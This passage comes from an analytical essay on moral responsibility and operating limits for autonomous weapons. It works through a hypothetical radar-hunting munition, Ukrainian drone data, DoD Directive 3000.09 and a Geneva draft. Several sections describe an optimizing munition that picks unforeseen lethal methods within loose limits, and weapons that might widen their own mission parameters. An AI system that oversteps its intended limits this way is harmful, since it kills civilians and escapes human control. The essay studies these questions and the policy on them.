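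If a weapon meets both conditions, Simpson and Müller think it may still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. Every engineered system has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have. Engineers don't have to build a road bridge that could survive a flood expected once in 300 years, and if such a flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. The tolerance level is separate from the operating envelope. A munition can kill a civilian inside its area and before its deadline, and the death may be one of the rare failures that are morally permissible.

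One accident rarely shows whether a weapon is reliable enough. If the standard allows one mistaken attack in 100, a munition that exactly meets it has almost a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten attacks. Three mistakes in the first ten would suggest that the munition falls short of the standard, since one that meets it would make that many in only about one of every 9,000 series of ten attacks.

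Simpson and Müller also distinguish responsibility from blame. A company that sells a valuable drug with a rare, serious side effect is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. This distinction is a good answer to the worry that a deployer might be blamed for something nobody could have foreseen. The deployer, or the state, can owe the victims an explanation and compensation without deserving punishment.

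### Three outcomes in the radar mission

In the first version of the mission, the commander allows one munition to attack only air-defence radars, within an area of 25 square kilometres and for 20 minutes, but sets no limit on its methods. The munition dives on the civilian weather radar. The commander knew this could happen, chose the area and accepted the risk, so all three grounds support ownership. Whether the commander deserves blame depends mainly on precautions. The weather radar doesn't move, so a no-strike circle could have protected it. Leaving out the circle was careless if including it would not have hindered the attack. If the enemy had parked its own radar beside the weather radar, the circle would have protected both, and the commander may have been justified in taking the risk.

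In the second version, the munition collapses the bridge onto the enemy radar and kills the passengers of a bus that was crossing. Nobody had thought of this method. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that at least one person is usually responsible when an autonomous weapon causes a war crime, but concedes that a subset of accidents is "murkier", and this case seems to be one of them.

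The three grounds no longer lead to the same answer. The commander controlled the launch and the area but not the method. Champagne and Tonkens would hold responsible whoever had accepted responsibility in advance, because that person accepted it for everything the weapon did. On Devitt's account, the commander is not morally responsible if the attack was truly unforeseeable. Simpson and Müller's account is hard to apply because it deals with malfunctions, and the munition did not malfunction. An army could still count the deaths towards the permitted rate if it had set that rate for all wrongful deaths, not only those from misidentified targets. But it would have no good way to estimate beforehand how often a method nobody had imagined would kill people.

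The most reasonable conclusion is that the commander is responsible for deciding to leave the method open, but not for the attack on the bridge. A commander who knows that the software searches for plans also knows that it may find one nobody expected. That knowledge is very general, but it is enough to make some launches reckless. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to do harm. Such doctrines might apply to a reckless commander without anyone having to pretend that the commander planned to kill the people on the bus.

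In the third version, the munition strikes a farm two kilometres outside its area. The limits count in the commander's favour because they record that the commander ruled out strikes there. In Simpson and Müller's bridge example, a lorry driver who ignores the posted weight limit is responsible if the bridge collapses, but if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. Similarly, a faulty position check would suggest that the manufacturer and the people who certified the munition are responsible.

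The commander is again responsible if they knew that the enemy was faking satellite signals in the valley and launched anyway, because the area limit was unreliable from the start. The commander is also responsible if they typed in the wrong coordinates, because the munition stayed inside the limits it was given and the strike was outside only the area the commander intended. But if the position check met the required reliability and failed in a very rare way, there may be nobody to blame.

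### Responsibility for the limits themselves

The commander often doesn't set the limits alone. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 followed their rules, but the software's criteria were too broad for that war. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that many states are building AI into teams of people and machines rather than into a single self-contained weapon. Programmers, analysts and planners may all shape what a munition can hit. The article warns against frameworks that assign responsibility to the wrong people.

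One worry is that the commander will then point to the planners, and the planners to the programmers, until nobody is held responsible. This assumes that responsibility comes in a fixed amount, so that giving some to one person takes it from another. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure that doesn't make this assumption. It scores a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made that person's own action decisive.

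If a board of five officers votes unanimously for loose default limits that need only three votes to pass, each member scores 1/3, because two others would have had to vote no for that member's vote to be decisive. If the vote was three to two, each member of the majority scores 1. The commander who activates the munition scores 1 in both cases, because there would have been no strike without the activation. Blaming the board more therefore doesn't mean blaming the commander less. But the measure doesn't account for what anyone knew, so it can't show that the commander and the board deserve equal blame.

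*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. This usefully corrects the idea that gaps are inevitable. In the bridge case, somebody could have added the rule "strike nothing except an air-defence radar", and leaving it out may itself be the fault. But "any" is too strong, because omitting a limit is negligent only if someone had reason to include it at the time.

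Making commanders answerable only for what they foresaw would also create a bad incentive. A commander who set tight limits and studied them would be responsible for almost every result, while one who set loose limits and asked no questions could claim to have been surprised. A fairer rule would treat declining to set a limit as a choice. If the commander knew the munition could be set to strike only the radar and left that setting off, the commander accepted the kinds of attack it would have excluded, including ones nobody had imagined. The commander still would not have chosen the attack on the bridge, but could no longer use surprise as a complete defence. If the manufacturer never offered such a setting, the question of responsibility applies first to the people who designed and bought the munition, and then to the commander if the commander knew the setting was missing.

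## What do tight limits cost militarily, and do they last?

Commanders will probably set more limits if they have to answer for the ones they leave off. Every limit prevents some attacks the commander would have wanted and some that nobody wanted. The loss in military value depends on the limit, whether the target can move, and how much the enemy knows.

### What each limit costs

Limits on target and area reduce a weapon's military value most when the target moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the order covers only that formation, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for its tanks one by one. Under a strict reading they may not, and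 the whole swarm would be wasted. A tight area limit could have the same result, since a tank driving in a straight line at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes.

A time limit makes a munition miss targets that appear late. Suppose a radar crew switches on its radar at unpredictable moments, once an hour on average, and the munition can find the radar only when it is on. The chance that the crew switches it on at least once is 28% during a 20-minute search and 63% during an hour. To reach 63% with 20-minute searches, the commander would have to send up to three munitions, one after another. The limit is less of a drawback if the munition can fly home, because an unsuccessful search then doesn't use up the weapon.

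Limits on actions and on the number of attacks also mean that more weapons are needed. In the earlier example, the munition had a 95% chance of destroying the radar by collapsing a bridge and an 80% chance with a direct dive. If the commander allows only the dive, two munitions are needed to reach about the same chance, 96%. If a drone carrying four missiles is limited to one attack, it returns with three unused, and other drones have to attack the remaining targets.

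Human approval slows the weapon down. In Ukraine, the radio link between pilot and drone can add a delay of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A lorry moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

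All these disadvantages grow if the enemy learns the limits. If munitions never strike within 200 metres of a school, a radar crew can park beside one. The laws of war forbid using civilians as a shield, but a crew that ignores the law gains protection and puts the children in more danger. A crew that knows about the 20-minute timer can keep its radar off until the timer expires. The munition is still useful in that case, because aircraft can cross the area for 20 minutes without the radar detecting them.

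An enemy can also learn the limits from wreckage. Katola reports that investigators could read the recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia drone because it was unencrypted. Encrypting the software and varying the settings both make this harder. If the timer varies between 10 and 30 minutes, for example, the crew don't know when it is safe to switch on again.

### Hit rates for guidance to a chosen target

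The best-known figures from Ukraine concern first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed. CSIS reports that automated navigation raises their success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's *War Room*, reports a rise in accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%.

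These figures are closer to informed estimates than to trial results, because CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance systems. The manual rates come from frontline operators, who told CSIS that success rates are 10–15% on most missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Automated guidance makes a hit roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely as it is with a highly skilled pilot, and 3.5 to eight times as likely as the 10–20% baseline, although CSIS puts the latter at three to four times in its summary. Much of the gain may therefore come from making up for pilots' inexperience. A "success" also often means only that the drone hit the tank somewhere, not that it hit a weak point or destroyed the tank.

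More importantly, a person still chooses the target in these systems. With the VGI-9, a widely used guidance kit, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks the system onto it. The software then takes over the final approach. Many Russian jammers protect a radius of 200–300 metres around a valuable object, while the software can typically lock on from about one kilometre in combat. The pilot can therefore choose the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, and the drone can still complete the strike if it loses contact inside. At 20 metres a second, a drone locked on from one kilometre would arrive 50 seconds after the pilot's choice.

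The rise to 70–80% thus comes from guiding the weapon to a target that someone has picked, and a limit that reserves that choice for a person would preserve most of the gain. The rise is not evidence that a weapon hits more often when it picks the target itself.

Letting the weapon choose should help mainly when the link fails before the pilot has found a target. This can happen because of long-range jamming, hills or sheer distance. If *q* is the chance that the link lasts until lock-on, *g* the hit rate after lock-on and *s* the hit rate when the weapon has to choose for itself, then:

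P(hit) = q × g + (1 − q) × s

If *q* is 70%, *g* is 75% and *s* is 40% (invented figures), the overall rate is about 65%. If the weapon may not choose, the last term disappears and the rate falls by 12 percentage points, to about 53%. If a better link raised *q* to 90%, the limit would lower the rate by only four points.

Armed forces have found several ways to keep a human choosing targets despite jamming. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted its long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) credits improved satellite navigation. Neither change requires the weapon to select its own targets.

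Ukraine's long-range attacks on refineries follow even tighter plans. A flight path usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and on some drones the software compares the ground below with stored maps when satellite signals fail. A Lyutyi drone operator told CSIS about receiving a 15–20-page plan that described the target and set out the mission minute by minute. The Lyutyi's final approach is mainly manual, yet the drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries. Planning in such detail sacrifices little military value against a refinery, which can't move, but would work much less well against the radar.

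### Drones that search for themselves

Reports disagree about how many drones in this war choose their own targets. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with the V2U coming closest, and that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". In June 2026, Valle's Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* reported that pilots still flew the drones to their targets by hand, and described full autonomy as possible but hardly desirable for military purposes. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* also reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

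Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that by December Russia had some drones and cruise missiles that could find, select and strike targets without an operator. Most likely, such weapons exist but most drones still depend on a person.

Recent attacks on Kyiv show what can happen when these weapons have loose limits. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told the Financial Times that a drone under jamming may keep searching for a target for as long as it has fuel. With different software, it strikes anywhere. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026) relays the newspaper's warning that such a drone could hit any building in the city.

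An attacker would lose little from a limit that ended the drone's flight over open ground if the drone had already lost its intended target. The attacker would lose more if the drone might have found another valuable target. A wandering drone also forces the defenders to respond. In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026), Beskrestnov says that jamming can't bring these drones down and that the missiles that work against them are all imported. Russia may benefit from making the defenders use up those missiles, even if the drone hits nothing important.

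The war has not provided a clean measurement of how much limits reduce military effectiveness. The CSIS and Kirichenko figures compare manual with automated guidance, not loose limits with tight ones. There may be no public trial that compares the same weapon under loose and tight limits. Such a trial would have to use the same targets, terrain and jamming for each. To reliably detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, testers would need roughly 290 flights under each set of limits. Measuring the rate of wrongful attacks would take longer, because such attacks should be rarer.

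### What limits save

Tight limits can also make a weapon more useful to the force that owns it. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and each one can draw a munition away from a real target. The X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, has a thermal camera that can show whether someone has driven a vehicle recently. A strike drone with a similar sensor could be restricted to attacking warm vehicles, which would make it less likely to hit a decoy.

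Suppose six of every ten apparent tanks are real, and the rule rejects 90% of the decoys and 20% of the real tanks. Without the rule, ten munitions hit six tanks and four decoys. With it, an average of 5.2 munitions hit 4.8 tanks and 0.4 decoys. If the other 4.8 munitions are reusable, they can return, and the force has saved them in exchange for missing 1.2 tanks. That exchange is worthwhile if munitions are scarce, but not if those tanks are about to break through.

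Area limits help prevent fire on friendly forces. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so even software that recognizes the model perfectly can't determine which side the crew is on. A boundary drawn around enemy-held ground helps distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones without better recognition, as long as the front line hasn't moved. Boundaries also let other units plan. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, complained that Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones. A jamming unit that knows where and when a munition will fly can avoid jamming that area for 20 minutes.

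Commanders may also be more willing to use a weapon if they know where it can't strike, so a tightly limited weapon could hit more targets overall even if each launch is less likely to succeed. Suppose a commander with troops nearby would launch a loosely limited munition on three of every ten occasions, and a tightly limited one on eight. If the loose munition hits 80% of the time and the tight one 50%, ten occasions would produce an average of 2.4 hits with the loose munition and four with the tight one.

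Some evidence suggests that armed forces prefer more control than the technology requires. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. This evidence is weak because policy and technical doubts could explain the practice just as well as commanders' preferences could.

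### Missile defence and search

The same limit can be cheap in missile defence and expensive in a search of enemy territory, or the reverse.

| Limit | Searching enemy territory | Defending a ship or base |
|---|---|---|
| Small area | Targets leave it or never enter it | Cheap, since a threat must come close to do harm |
| Short running time | Misses targets that appear late | Leaves gaps unless the crew keep renewing it |
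| Few attacks | More flights for each target | A large salvo gets through |
| Narrow target class | Misses altered or unfamiliar vehicles | Misses unfamiliar missiles and drones |
| Approval of each attack | Needs a link that the enemy can jam | Uses up the few seconds available |

An attack must enter a defensive weapon's area to hit what the weapon defends, but the defenders can't choose when the attack comes or how many missiles it includes. Suppose four missiles are 40 seconds from a ship. A gun that needs ten seconds for each can engage all four. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve each target before the gun can start on it, the gun can engage only two.

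A cap on the number of attacks could be just as dangerous. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities, according to *Defining Autonomy*. That is an average of 178 a day, but they don't arrive evenly.

This supports letting weapons like the Phalanx make more attacks with less human approval, since the Phalanx defends a small area and a sailor can stop it. By default, a munition that searches a valley isn't confined to a small area and has no one who can stop it. The need for speed is also a weaker reason to reduce human approval for such a munition, because a radar usually takes minutes to pack up, not seconds.

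### The rules against widening

People may want to change a weapon's limits two years after it enters service if the limits no longer suit it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon to pass both stages of senior approval again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before. The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside what the earlier review approved.

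If officials approved the radar-hunting munition for deserts, a version for farmland or one that also attacked command vehicles should need a new review, because the first changes the environment and the second changes the target set. But if the original approval covered "military vehicles in all terrain", neither version would need one. The breadth of the first approval therefore matters as much as the rule about later changes.

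The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service that owns it asks. The directive compares the new version with the one officials approved, not with the previous update, so a series of small changes should count together, but this helps only if someone keeps track of the total.

The rule refers to modified versions of a weapon, so it is harder to apply to an unmodified one. If the enemy starts using decoys that look like civilian lorries, the munition may become much more dangerous without any change to its software. The directive calls for monitoring and further testing when the operating environment changes, but it does not clearly require a new senior review. It also requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. If a weapon was exempt from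 senior review because it defends a base, commanders need specific approval to send it to search elsewhere.

The directive's exemption from senior review for defensive weapons has grown. In 2012 it covered local defence of crewed platforms and bases. The 2023 version added the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the place it protects. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). That is fair for the directive as a whole, but a weapon that protects a drone over enemy territory operates in a much less familiar place than a ship's gun, and both are exempt.

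The December 2025 Geneva draft addresses a different danger, that the weapon widens its own limits. The draft would bar weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters, so if the munition found nothing, it could not extend its search from 20 minutes to an hour. A person could still extend it, and the draft doesn't specify how much that person must know.

The bar on modifying parameters also allows an optimizing munition to find a new method within them. If the commander never restricted the method, the munition can collapse the bridge without modifying any parameter.

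The draft deals separately with changes made by people. GGE on LAWS would have states review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects and engages targets, or its expected effects, to ensure that it complies with the laws of war. This review covers whether the new version is lawful, whereas the American one also covers whether officials have already approved it. A lawful but much looser version could therefore pass the Geneva review without anyone having to justify loosening the limits.

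### Pressures to widen

Software changes far more often than senior officials usually meet. In Ukraine, the team behind a network of acoustic sensors needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone or missile, and then updates the whole network remotely. Makers of target-recognition software also retrain it frequently because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. If weekly updates each raised the rate of mistaken attacks by 2%, the rate would be 2.8 times as high after a year, although no single update would look substantial. Updates can also lower the rate, but nobody can tell which has happened without testing.

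The American directive requires testing after software changes to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. It also requires further tests of any new operating states (conditions the system can be in). Developers must show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, which is a sensible safeguard but also lets a unit add a target class quickly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. The guidance isn't specific to weapons, but it also favours faster software changes.

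The most persuasive requests to loosen limits arise when the enemy adapts to them. If radar crews learn to hide for 20 minutes, the obvious response is a 40-minute timer. If they move into villages, someone will propose a smaller no-strike circle. Each request may be reasonable, but the enemy can adapt again once it is granted. Better intelligence or a less predictable timer would sometimes solve the same problem without looser limits.

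The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and this will add to the pressure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September, promising to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let troops and engineers "rapidly iterate" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan would also move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

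A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command's initial operations. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate memo that aims to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones.

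The review still applies to weapons bought quickly, because the directive's definition of fielding covers rapid acquisition and prototypes once the forces put them to operational use. In practice, though, a unit that changes its drones every few weeks must decide much more often whether a change is substantial, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. *Defining Autonomy* argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. But it recommends that American forces experiment in training and exercises, where they could try wider limits without endangering civilians in a war zone.

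Suppliers' limits are also under pressure. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against it.

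Some senators want firmer checks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Horowitz is less worried about the coming rewrite of the directive because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for failures that hurt the user, such as missed targets and fire on friendly troops, but less reassuring when a wider limit improves the hit rate and most of the added risk falls on civilians. Incident reports would reveal a widened limit only after something had gone wrong. Regularly comparing each weapon's current settings with those that officials approved could reveal it earlier.
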